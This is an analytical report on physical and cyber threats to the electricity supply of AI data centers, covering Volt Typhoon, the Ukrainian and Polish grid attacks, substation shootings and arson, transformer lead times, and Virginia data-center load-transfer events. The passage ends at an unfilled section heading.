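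The passage quoted by Schneier in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission. According to SecurityWeek, American officials thought the hacking was meant to scare the United States away from getting involved over Taiwan. The account depends on unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. If accurate, it supports the agencies' view of who was responsible and suggests that the intrusions serve partly as a threat. Such a threat works only if the other side knows about it, which seems inconsistent with the group's efforts to stay hidden.

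Chinese hackers also break into energy organizations for reasons other than sabotage. In August 2026 US authorities disrupted the tools of another Chinese state-sponsored group, QTFY. Its targets included power companies and the Department of Energy, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Lawfare reports that QTFY's customers included China's security ministry and its military. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* thought the campaign looked like "classic espionage" because of its length and the theft of data. A Chinese intrusion at a power company is therefore not enough to show a plan for sabotage, and the agencies' case against Volt Typhoon depends on the details of its behavior.

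### Why the intruders are hard to find and remove

Volt Typhoon rarely installs malicious programs, which are what security software usually looks for. It signs in with employees' stolen passwords and uses administrative tools already on the network, so its activity looks like that of the company's own staff. It also deletes some of the records of what it did. To notice it, a utility has to know in detail what normal activity on its network looks like, and many utilities do not know this.

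The problem is worse in OT. Tonkin points out that when Voltzite copies a machine's configuration, it looks like an engineer troubleshooting. Of the industrial companies Dragos worked with, 56 percent could not see activity in their OT networks, and 82 percent had no rule for when an unexplained fault should lead to a cyber investigation. Dragos sells the monitoring that would fill this gap, so its figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that staff at many companies could mistake early sabotage for a worn part or an operator's error.

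The hackers also hide where they are connecting from by passing their traffic through other people's devices, such as home and office routers, so that a victim sees a connection from an ordinary address. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department broke up one such network. Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication, thought the operation had a real effect, but noted that it covered only the American part of the network and that restarting a router would leave it open to reinfection.

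Volt Typhoon relied more on another method. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, found that since late 2023 the group had been building short-lived chains of hijacked devices, which the researchers call Silent Train (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). Volt Typhoon can assemble a new chain in under two minutes, uses it for about four hours on average and then takes it apart, so the police have no fixed network to seize.

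Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including some in energy and water, and warns that it has not seen all of the activity. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The victims range from universities to defense contractors, so the total is a poor measure of how many power companies the group has entered.

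A utility that discovers intruders still has to remove them, and changing one password is not enough if they have copied all of them. At Littleton, federal officials first asked to keep watching the hackers for about another month to learn how they worked, which left the network exposed during that time. The network let anyone with an administrator's account go everywhere. The utility later rebuilt it from scratch with CISA's help and separated the important parts from one another.

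Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters in February 2026 that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove Volt Typhoon, but that many smaller utilities, especially in water, will never be able to. His opinion is hard to test because it concerns intrusions nobody has found. But Littleton needed the FBI to tell it about the break-in, even though it was better prepared than some utilities, having begun to install sensors on its OT a month or two earlier.

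### Access and the ability to cause a long outage

An intruder in a utility's office network is still several steps from turning off a data center. The hackers would have to cross into the OT network, learn how that utility's equipment is set up, find the controls that affect the data center and act before staff noticed. The agencies confirmed the first step in one case. Dragos's findings suggest the hackers are now working on the second. Neither the agencies nor Dragos has published evidence of a rehearsed plan to cut off a particular customer.

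Even an attacker who managed all of this might cause only a short outage. If hackers open a breaker, a crew can often go to the substation and close it by hand. Hackers have cut electricity by opening breakers, notably in Ukraine, but in December 2025 attackers reached operational control systems at Polish energy sites without causing customer outages. Stolen relay documents might help attackers destroy a large transformer and cause an outage lasting months, though the published findings do not show that Volt Typhoon could do this.

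In Dragos's exercises, electric companies had major problems with detecting an attack but none with recovering from it. Tonkin's briefing also gives recovery times of one to three weeks, apparently across all the industries Dragos works with. A stoppage of that length might cost an AI developer a great deal of money, but it is much shorter than the six months or more that would matter in most AI race scenarios.

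Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*, however, warns power companies that attackers can disrupt their operations without direct access to grid controls. For example, a company may halt operations itself if it no longer trusts its computers. Intruders who had entered a utility in several places could also cut power again after each repair, until staff found every foothold or disconnected the system from outside networks. Repeated outages could delay a training run longer than a single one, but each would give investigators more evidence.

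*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), an entry in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents research database, reflects this uncertainty. It classifies the case as data theft and hijacking, describes it as a long-running espionage campaign, and notes the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. This fits the public record, in which the hackers have carried out espionage and may intend sabotage.

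### What this means for AI data centers

The published accounts of these intrusions name few victims, and Microsoft and Dragos describe most of the others only by sector, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the affected utilities supply an AI data center. Neither Dragos nor the American Public Power Association mentions an AI data center among Littleton's customers. These accounts do not establish a link between Volt Typhoon and the supply of any particular AI campus, though one is possible.

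AI was probably not the original motive, because access that was at least five years old in February 2024 began in 2019 or earlier, before companies were building gigawatt campuses for AI. American officials think the group chose its targets to slow the movement of American forces in a conflict, most likely over Taiwan. Investigators found traces of the group in Guam and near other US military bases.

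But access to a utility is useful against any of its customers. If a campus opens in the territory of a utility that Volt Typhoon entered years ago, the group may gain a way to threaten it without extra effort. It could also try to enter other utilities, and the 2025 intrusions took place while the largest AI campuses were under construction. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that China prepares in peacetime to disrupt a rival's infrastructure, as MAIM theorists assume, but not that China intends to target AI.

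Littleton also isn't a perfect model for the utility that powers a large campus, because it isn't part of the bulk power system. The companies that run the high-voltage lines such a campus needs are often large, and Lee says several of the largest electricity companies can find the hackers. The water utility that supplies a campus's evaporative cooling may be much more like Littleton. If Lee is right about small water utilities, a site's cooling water could be less well protected than its electricity.

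In an example that applies more directly to data centers, the advisory from CISA, NSA and FBI warns that Volt Typhoon's access could allow it to manipulate the heating and air conditioning of server rooms. The agencies do not report that it has done so. To reach the much larger cooling plant of an AI data center, the hackers would generally have to break into the network of the site's operator, which may have a far better security team than a town's power department.

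Satellite images already show an AI campus and its substation, so stolen maps probably matter less for it than for other targets. An attacker who wanted to interrupt the supply for weeks would need to know how the relays are set, which other lines could take over the load and how quickly the utility could switch to them. Satellite images do not show this, but Volt Typhoon has collected documents with roughly this kind of information from at least one victim.

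### The response

The US government has tried to break up the networks of hijacked devices, warn companies and help small utilities find intruders. In April 2026 CISA and partners in countries including Britain, Germany and Japan issued another warning about Chinese groups that use such devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The American Public Power Association has used government funds to award more than $14 million to 32 utilities for cybersecurity, including the program that put sensors in Littleton. Those 32 are a small share of the country's local power and water companies.

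These measures aim to keep the hackers out or to find them. On May 5, 2026, CISA launched a newer program, CI Fortify, on the assumption that some will get through. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) says CISA encourages operators to prepare for a crisis in which attackers disrupt communications and connections to other companies while trying to enter the operators' systems. According to ComplexDiscovery, the program applies to all 16 sectors that the government regards as critical infrastructure, and operators are asked to build isolation and recovery abilities.

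Isolation means disconnecting a utility's OT from its business network and from outside companies before an attack can spread. The American Hospital Association (2026) notes that this could let essential services continue during an emergency instead of shutting down completely. A utility therefore has to know in advance which connections it can cut and whether its equipment will run without them.

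Recovery is the fallback if isolation fails. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises clients that CISA wants operators to keep current records of their operational technology and copies of important settings, and to practice replacing compromised systems and running equipment by hand. CISA also wants them to check whether repairs depend on anything that might be unavailable in a crisis, such as a software maker's licensing server.

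This approach is well suited to defending against hackers like Volt Typhoon, because a utility can limit the harm without first finding every intruder. If staff can run the grid by hand for several weeks, hidden access to the office network is worth much less to an attacker. Isolation helps less if the hackers are already inside the OT when the utility disconnects it. Running the grid by hand also takes people, and Lawler said Littleton did not have enough specialist staff even to rebuild its own network. CISA can encourage such a utility to hold drills but will struggle to make up for a shortage of engineers.

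A data center operator could use the same planning for its own pumps and chillers, but it may not be able to rely on the utility's plan, because CI Fortify is meant to protect essential services. A utility with limited capacity in a crisis would probably supply hospitals, waterworks and homes before restoring a gigawatt for model training. The AI site could therefore remain without power longer than its neighbors even if the plan worked as intended.

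## Past attacks that cut electricity

Hackers linked to Russia have gone further than Volt Typhoon by cutting power in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Physical attacks by gunmen and arsonists have also caused blackouts in the United States and Germany.

No reliable count of such attacks exists. Case reports mostly cover attacks that did visible harm, and many failed attempts probably stay secret. Data centers are especially hard to assess because, according to the American Security Project, their owners rarely disclose physical intrusions and have no general duty to do so. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how long an outage lasts than of how often attackers succeed.

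### Ukraine

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's center for sharing threat information. On the afternoon of December 23, hackers struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. One company lost 30 substations for three hours. Outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

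The companies switched to manual operation and restored power that evening, but the hackers had damaged communication devices in the substations beyond repair, and two months later the companies were still running their networks under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was brief and affected a small share of consumers, though they expect the companies would call it high or critical. A data center on one of those networks would have lost grid power for a few hours, and would then have depended on a utility less able to handle the next fault.

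The hackers may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks beforehand. That is a lot of work for an outage of a few hours if the only aim is to stop a data center.

A year later, just before midnight on December 17, 2016, a substation outside Kyiv went down and part of the city lost power for just over an hour, according to the BBC's *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'*. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* gives the loss as 200 MW, about a fifth of the city's usage at that time of night. By that estimate, all of Kyiv was using about as much power as the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw now.

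Joe Slowik of Dragos later reexamined the 2016 attack. SecurityWeek reports that he thinks the hackers also meant to disable protective relays, so that high-voltage equipment would be exposed to a surge when staff restored the power. If that had caused physical damage, the outage could have lasted for months. The attempt failed because the hackers had made errors in their code, and Slowik acknowledges that other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway.

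This attack came closer than the other Ukrainian attacks to causing the kind of stoppage that would matter in an AI race. Slowik inferred the hackers' goal from the tools they left behind, so that goal is less certain than the outage itself. But his inference suggests that cyber outages have been short partly because attacks failed, and that better code might have made this one much worse.

The third Ukrainian attack took less time to prepare. Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, was inside an infrastructure organization's network by June 2022 and cut power on October 10. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues investigated the case for Mandiant, Google's security company. They estimate in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) that the group may have needed only two months to develop the part of the attack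 that affected the substations. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media's *Ukraine’s power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* (2023).

Mandiant's account does not give the number of customers affected or the amount of power lost. Russian missiles were also striking infrastructure in the same city, so it is hard to know how much the hacking added to the disruption. Proska and colleagues lack the evidence to say whether Russia coordinated the hacking with the strikes, but they suspect that Sandworm had its attack ready about three weeks early and was waiting for the right moment, which pre-positioning is meant to allow.

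### Poland

On December 29, 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to wreck equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyberattack response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

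The attackers damaged control and communication devices at the farms, and the grid companies lost contact with them. The turbines and solar panels kept generating, and CERT Polska found that the national grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped. At the large plant, security software blocked the destructive program, though there had been suspicious activity in the network since March.

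The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. The public learned of this attack only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened.

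Each wind and solar farm connects to the grid through its own substation, as an AI campus does, so in that respect the farms are a closer comparison than Ukraine's distribution networks. The loss of remote control at the farms did not interrupt the flow of power. The attack on the smaller plant is more worrying for campuses that generate their own electricity, because it shows that hackers can stop a turbine. It also shows that the public record can be incomplete, since the best-known account of the Polish attacks left out this generator shutdown for more than seven months.

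### Gunfire and arson

In April 2013, gunmen fired on a high-voltage substation at Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They knocked out 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to *Utility Attacks* (2014) by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power around the substation and avoided a major blackout. Repairs took 27 days, and would have taken longer if PG&E had needed to order 17 new transformers.

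Damage to a major substation does not always cause an outage. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* describes a fire that destroyed the control building of an Arkansas substation in 2013 without interrupting service. But in Florida in 2005, gunfire at a substation led to an explosion and a local blackout. According to the report, other incidents occur fairly regularly, but vandals and careless hunters cause most of them.

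Attacks on smaller substations can affect nearby customers more than attacks on larger ones. On December 3, 2022, gunfire damaged two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Duke restored power to the last of them on December 7. Attacks on distribution substations around that time caused significant outages without affecting the regional transmission system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security*. The damage at Metcalf was far greater, but the grid there had other routes for the power.

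Arsonists have cut off electricity in Berlin by burning cables. On September 9, 2025, a fire at two pylons in the southeast of the city cut off about 50,000 customers, some of them for around 60 hours. On January 3, 2026, another fire destroyed cables on a bridge in the southwest, cutting power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in freezing weather. The grid company reconnected the last of them on January 7.

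Anonymous letters claimed responsibility for both attacks, and both letters mentioned AI. The September letter named the technology park at Adlershof as the target and listed AI among the industries there, along with robotics, space technology and arms. The January letter, written in the name of a far-left group called Vulkangruppe, mainly condemned fossil fuels but also complained about the energy AI consumes. Such letters are propaganda and can be hard to authenticate, so they are only moderate evidence of motive.

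The September fire is the closest of these cases to an attack on an AI data center's power supply. People who objected to technology companies burned the companies' power cables rather than entering their buildings. Most of those who lost power were residents, and there is no public evidence that the fire stopped any AI training.

Other opponents of AI have considered attacking data centers more directly. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found a growing number of online threats to sabotage AI data centers, with motives ranging from job losses to religion. The American Security Project reports that protesters have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other power equipment outside data centers, but it does not describe the incidents or their effects. The Soufan Center also warns that extremists and foreign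 adversaries could end up helping each other. A state that wanted to deny involvement might find extremists useful, much as Delaney imagines China paying local criminals.

### How the outages compare

| Attack | Customers or power lost | Time until supply returned | Equipment damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 (cyber) | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Communication devices and computers |
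| Kyiv, December 2016 (cyber) | 200 MW | Just over 1 hour | No known lasting damage to high-voltage equipment |
| Ukraine, October 2022 (cyber) | No public figure | Less than a day | Data on office computers |
| Poland, December 2025 (cyber) | One steam turbine stopped; heat supply continued | Short; no exact public figure | Control and communication devices |
| Metcalf, April 2013 (gunfire) | No major outage | Not applicable; repairs took 27 days | 17 large transformers |
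| Moore County, December 2022 (gunfire) | About 45,000 customers | About 4 days | Equipment at two substations |
| Berlin, September 2025 (arson) | About 50,000 customers | Up to about 60 hours | High-voltage cables |
| Berlin, January 2026 (arson) | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 4 days | Power cables |

The cyberattacks caused outages of less than a day, while three of the four physical attacks caused outages of two and a half to four days. Most of the difference was repair time, because the arsonists and gunmen damaged lines and transformers and the hackers did not.

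The table covers only eight cases, and they differ in more than the method of attack. The Metcalf attack caused the most expensive damage but the smallest outage. Even the longest outages lasted days, and customers never had to wait for a manufacturer to build a new large transformer. Individuals or small groups appear to have carried out the physical attacks, whereas a state could send more people to more places at once. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to what such groups can do, but it may understate what a state could do.

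Most households have no backup power, but a data center with batteries and generators for its full load could have kept running through the Kyiv outage, and perhaps through the one in 2015. Microsoft's GPU fleet near Atlanta, which has no such backup, would have stopped in either case. During a four-day outage like the one in Moore County, even a site with generators would have needed repeated fuel deliveries.

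A campus is also harder to reconnect than a city. After an attack, a utility can often restore a city district by district as it finds spare capacity on other lines. A campus that needs hundreds of megawatts might get only part of its power back that way. It might also have only one substation. The rerouting that protected customers at Metcalf would help if the damage was farther up the grid, but not if the campus's own substation was wrecked. The site would then need a second connection, a spare transformer or enough generation of its own.

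However, an AI company can protect its campus substations better than utilities can protect theirs. Utilities have thousands of substations, many remote and unstaffed, while an AI company has one or a few next to a site that already has guards.

### Why large transformers are slow to replace

Manufacturers build most high-voltage transformers to order for a specific place in the grid, so a utility usually can't take one from another substation and install it unchanged. According to the Congressional Research Service, the engineering design alone can take three to four months. Workers then wind the copper wire around the core by hand, with frequent checks, and the finished unit goes through extensive tests. Production generally runs on a single line, so new orders have to wait behind earlier ones.

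In 2010, these steps took 5 to 12 months at American factories and 6 to 16 months at foreign ones, though some orders took more than 20 months. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's figures, delays that were exceptional then are now normal. The way transformers are built has changed little, so most of the added time is probably spent waiting in the queue. A government could shorten the wait by moving an urgent order to the front, but the manufacturer would still have to design, wind and test the transformer.

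Delivering a replacement transformer adds to the delay. The Congressional Research Service describes a 345-kilovolt transformer that weighs 435 tons with its cooling oil. In 2015, the United States had fewer than 20 railcars that could carry 500 tons or more, and some older substations no longer had a working rail line nearby. Trucks need special permits and have to avoid weak bridges and low tunnels. A new campus may be easier to reach than an old substation, because its builders recently brought in the original transformers.

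The best protection is a compatible spare transformer. Utilities keep few spares because of the cost, and one regional grid reported 29 for its 188 transformers at 500 kilovolts. An AI company could afford one more easily. The US Department of Energy has reported factory prices of $2 million to $7.5 million, before transport and installation. Prices may have risen since, but even $15 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the cost of the $16 billion Michigan campus. The main obstacle for an AI company is the wait for delivery, which it can avoid by ordering the spare with the original equipment. A spare is more likely to survive an attack if it is stored some distance from the units it would replace.

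A company without a spare transformer could try to borrow one. Since 2006, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, has run a program that requires its members to keep transformers for one another. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2015 that members are required to share them only after a documented, coordinated act of terrorism has disabled a substation and the president has declared an emergency. Covert sabotage of one company's supply might not meet either condition, especially if it looked like an ordinary fault. The program also allows voluntary sharing in other emergencies, but a utility might hesitate to give up its only spare for a data center. NERC also keeps a confidential catalog of spares, but their owners don't have to lend them.

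Mobile transformers could shorten the wait from months to days. The Department of Homeland Security paid for prototypes that were smaller, lighter and quicker to install than a normal unit, and a Texas utility put three of them into service during a drill in 2012. They worked well and cost about the same as conventional transformers. The design could have replaced about a quarter of the country's 345-kilovolt units, but by May 2015 the manufacturer had received no commercial orders. As of that date, then, the lack of buyers was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

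Rerouting is the fastest remedy because it needs no new equipment. Grid planners generally work out in advance how to send power around one major substation if it is lost. If an attacker disables several in the same area, the remaining lines may not be able to carry the load, and the utility may have to ration electricity through rolling blackouts.

### The security standard for key substations

After Metcalf, the US government made physical security compulsory for some substations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission grid, approved NERC's standard CIP-014 in November 2014. The standard requires certain owners of transmission lines to identify their critical substations and control centers, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan. Independent reviewers check the work.

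A substation counts as critical only if its loss could make the wider grid unstable, break it into separate parts or start a chain of failures. This test leaves out most substations. Secure the Grid, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules, complains in *Loopholes in Grid Physical Security Identified* that the standard has loopholes and covers very few facilities. Moore County supports the group's point about coverage. State regulators, not FERC, are responsible for the physical security of distribution substations like those in Moore County, according to the Congressional Research Service.

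Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to examine whether the standard covered the right substations and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection. NERC decided that the coverage was appropriate. But it found that companies were assessing their risks inconsistently and that some had not done enough technical work to justify their conclusions, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

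The revised standard therefore changes how owners decide which substations are critical, but not what they must do to protect them. Owners must document their methods, study how the grid would behave both immediately after an attack and once it had settled, and consider whether an attacker could hit neighboring facilities together. FERC (2026) approved the revision on September 10. Industry resistance makes broader rules less likely. RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a news digest, reports that panelists at a FERC and NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum security against physical attacks. Protecting thousands of substations would be expensive, and utilities would generally pass the cost on to customers.

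CIP-014 is a poor fit for AI data centers because it protects the stability of the grid, not the electricity supply of any particular customer. If a substation serves one campus and the rest of the grid would stay stable without it, its owner may have no duty under the standard to protect it, even if the campus is training one of the world's most advanced models. Data centers have no federal minimum standard for physical security either. The American Security Project wants Congress to create one and to recognize AI data centers as their own critical infrastructure sector.

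Federal reliability rules may soon apply to data centers. On October 21, 2026, NERC asked FERC for permission to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication. NERC is concerned about how these sites' electrical behavior affects the grid, rather than the risk of an attack on them.

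## Grid faults that made data centers switch to backup power

Accidental faults are better evidence than attacks of how data centers respond to a disturbed grid, because they are more common and grid companies publish detailed records of them. The best-documented cases come from northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Three times since July 2024, data centers there have suddenly moved more than a gigawatt of electricity demand from the grid to their own backup power.

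At least two of these cases began with an equipment failure on a single power line. Sabotage that brought down the same line would have caused much the same electrical fault, so the accidents are natural experiments.

### The Virginia event of July 22, 2026

At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve holding it on a 230-kilovolt line owned by Dominion Energy, the local utility. The apparent cause was an overheated connection with badly tightened bolts, according to Dominion's preliminary findings in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The slides also include data from PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

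Protective relays detected the short circuit, and breakers cut off the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current (about 33 to 50 milliseconds). Engineers call this a normally cleared fault, because the protection worked and the rest of the grid stayed energized. Breakers on such lines then close again automatically, since many faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to restore the line caused another short circuit and voltage dip, until the breakers locked open after about 80 seconds.

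The data centers detected the disturbance and began switching to backup power. Dominion recorded the loss of 2,970 MW of load 24 seconds after the first fault. This loss raised the voltage on the surrounding grid, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW of load disconnected. PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage that the first one caused. Two more attempts to restore the line failed just before the second loss, so further voltage dips may also have contributed.

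The grid now had far more generation than demand. Its frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. PJM told power plants to produce less, while automatic equipment and Dominion's operators lowered the voltage. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the reliability standard allows 30. The data centers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

Accounts of the event give different totals because they measure different things. Demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW, or about 3.8 percent. PJM's presentation rounds the drop to 3,800 MW, and Utility Dive also uses PJM's regional figures. Dominion measured only its own zone and found a drop of 3,869 MW, which fits the "nearly 3.9 GW" in PJM's later statements. The two waves add up to more, 4,069 MW, perhaps because some load had returned before the second one. Henry's *Large Load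 Risk*, an article from the Texas regional reliability body, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first wave alone.

### The earlier events

The July 2026 event closely resembled one on the evening of July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six voltage dips over 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it disconnected by data centers' own controls and none by the utility's equipment.

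NERC talked to the owners and found that their backup systems behaved differently. A battery UPS normally takes over the load during a voltage dip and returns it to the grid soon after the dip ends. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. These systems usually stay on diesel until staff manually switch them back to the grid.

Other sites had a control that counts voltage dips and, after a set number in quick succession, switches the site to backup power on the assumption that the grid is unreliable. The site then stays on backup until somebody reconnects it to the grid. At the third dip in the 2024 incident, about 1,260 MW of load switched to backup and did not return to the grid for hours. NERC concluded that most of the loss came from the interaction between these counters and the utility's automatic attempts to restore the line.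 Both systems worked as intended, but their designers had not coordinated them.

In January 2025, NERC advised grid companies to consider data centers when setting up automatic reclosing. But Dominion's timeline for July 2026 shows attempts to restore the line at almost exactly the same intervals as in 2024, and the grid lost about two and a half times as much load. Dominion has not said how much of the 2026 loss came from counters. The load returned faster than in 2024, which suggests that either the controls or the operators' response had changed.

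The event of February 17, 2025, was again about 1,500 MW and occurred in Dominion's zone, but PJM gives few other details. It matters mainly as evidence that the 2024 event was not isolated. POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, cites a NERC count of two data center events above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW. Cryptocurrency mines have also cut their demand after normally cleared faults, as NERC (2026) describes in a second incident review.

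### What happened to the computers

The computers in Virginia seem to have kept running. In a typical transfer, according to Savalia, the UPS takes over, the generators get a signal to start and the facility continues "without dropping a transaction". Savalia is an engineer whose employer owns many data centers, and the account describes transfers in general, not what happened at the buildings affected in July. Neither PJM nor Dominion reports that computers stopped, but grid companies see how much power a site draws, not what its servers are doing.

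If Savalia is right, a saboteur who cut that line to stop the computing would have failed completely. The grid had other routes for the power, and the data centers had backup power they did not need. This is strong evidence that disabling a single power line near a data center does not always interrupt its work.

The Virginia case is weaker evidence about the newest AI campuses. Virginia's data centers largely serve the internet and cloud customers, and their owners built them to survive an outage. A GPU hall without a UPS, like Microsoft's near Atlanta, has less stored energy to keep it running through even a 50-millisecond voltage dip. Whether its machines would keep running depends on how far the voltage falls and how much energy the power supplies and any other storage can provide. If they stopped, the training run would stop too, even though the grid connection would be working again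 almost at once.

The amount of load that switched to backup power also suggests that sites differ in how they respond to faults. It equaled about 60 percent of the highest demand Dominion has recorded for the two northern Virginia clusters, so a good deal of computing load probably stayed on the grid throughout.

### The strain on the grid

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they have much less experience with a sudden loss of demand. When demand drops suddenly, frequency and voltage rise, and generators have to cut their output quickly. If voltage rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect, as may have happened in the second wave in July.

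PJM's descriptions of the danger vary. In August it said the grid had suffered no significant reliability impact. By November, when it was asking regulators for new rules and so had a reason to stress the danger, PJM (2026) said that transfers on this scale "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid." Both statements can be true, since operators can handle a serious threat without harm. The measurements support a middle view, because frequency rose about twice as far above normal as it did in 2024 but recovered well within the permitted time.

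The next loss could be larger. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing load and forecasts additions of up to 30 gigawatts by 2030. Companies also copy electrical designs from one campus to the next. Savalia argues that this makes thousands of devices with nearly identical settings respond together, even though each one is sensible by itself.

For an attacker, the effect on the grid could matter more than the effect on any one site. If a mass transfer to backup power led to a wider blackout, it would also reach AI halls that have no backup and are far from the original fault. In October, PJM (2026) told federal regulators that coordinated malicious acts remained a threat to reliability. But an attacker who caused a regional blackout would risk much harsher retaliation. None of the three accidents came close to causing a regional blackout, so that risk remains a projection.

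Data centers can also disturb the grid in other ways. During the July event, equipment at one data center fed current back into the faulty line three times, according to Dominion. AI training also causes large swings in demand, even when there is no fault. The head of a company that builds small power systems told Malik that half the load of a gigawatt data center can switch on and off every few seconds.

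### Running on backup for days

None of the Virginia events tested how long backup power can last. In July 2026 the data centers were disconnected from the grid for at most half an hour. The sites that stayed on backup power for hours in 2024 could have reconnected sooner, but their control settings kept them off the grid. A campus could need backup power for much longer if an attack destroyed its own transformers, because replacements can take years to arrive.

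Fuel would become a problem first. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the 500 MW site that Challa and colleagues use as an example would need about 35,000 gallons an hour, or 840,000 gallons a day. A road tanker carries around 9,000 gallons, so one would have to arrive about every 15 minutes. Fuel stored on site would delay the need for deliveries but would not reduce daily consumption.

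A regional outage would be harder still, because neighboring sites would all need tankers at once. If the 3,800 MW that left the grid in July had stayed on diesel for a full day, the data centers would have burned about 6.4 million gallons, or roughly 700 tanker loads. Contracts with fuel suppliers help in an ordinary outage at one building, but they are less reliable when every customer in a county calls the same suppliers, or when hospitals and water companies also need fuel. An AI developer could stretch its supply by pausing training and powering only the cooling, storage and network, but the attack would still have interrupted training.

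Generators can also fail to start. A large site with 200 generators can easily tolerate one or two failures, but it cannot tolerate many failures from a single cause, such as contaminated fuel or a fault in shared controls. The mass transfers in Virginia show that seemingly independent equipment can respond to the same disturbance in the same way.

During a heat wave in July 2026, the US government treated these generators as an emergency reserve for the grid. The Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to run them so that homes would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM (2026) lists two warnings that month about emergency use of backup generators. Officials evidently expected the machines to run for more than a few minutes. The episode also supports the earlier point about priorities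 in a crisis, since the authorities put households ahead of data centers for grid power.

A second grid connection can reduce the need for diesel, but only if the site can switch to it quickly. On the night of March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, and tens of thousands of homes and businesses lost power. Heathrow Airport had other connections to the grid, but it closed for most of the next day because staff needed many hours to reconfigure its internal power network and restart its systems. An AI campus is simpler to run than an airport, but it would face the same problem if its second connection could not carry the full load or if its staff had never practiced switching to it.

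### Wear from AI's own power swings

The power swings that Malik describes may also leave backup equipment at AI sites in worse condition than its age suggests. *AI数据中心用电新难题*, 董静's Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg investigation, adds that operators sometimes have to replace the batteries that smooth these swings after only weeks or months. The reporters spoke to more than thirty power specialists in the United States and Europe, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to one badly built site. However, some of those specialists sell equipment that would solve it, and the report does not measure how often backup fails when needed.

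A person involved in data center financing told Bloomberg that some facilities were running only about 80 percent of the time. This is one anonymous estimate and may describe the worst cases. If it is accurate, those sites already lose the equivalent of 73 days a year, and a two-day outage caused by sabotage would add very little to that.

### Rules to keep data centers on the grid

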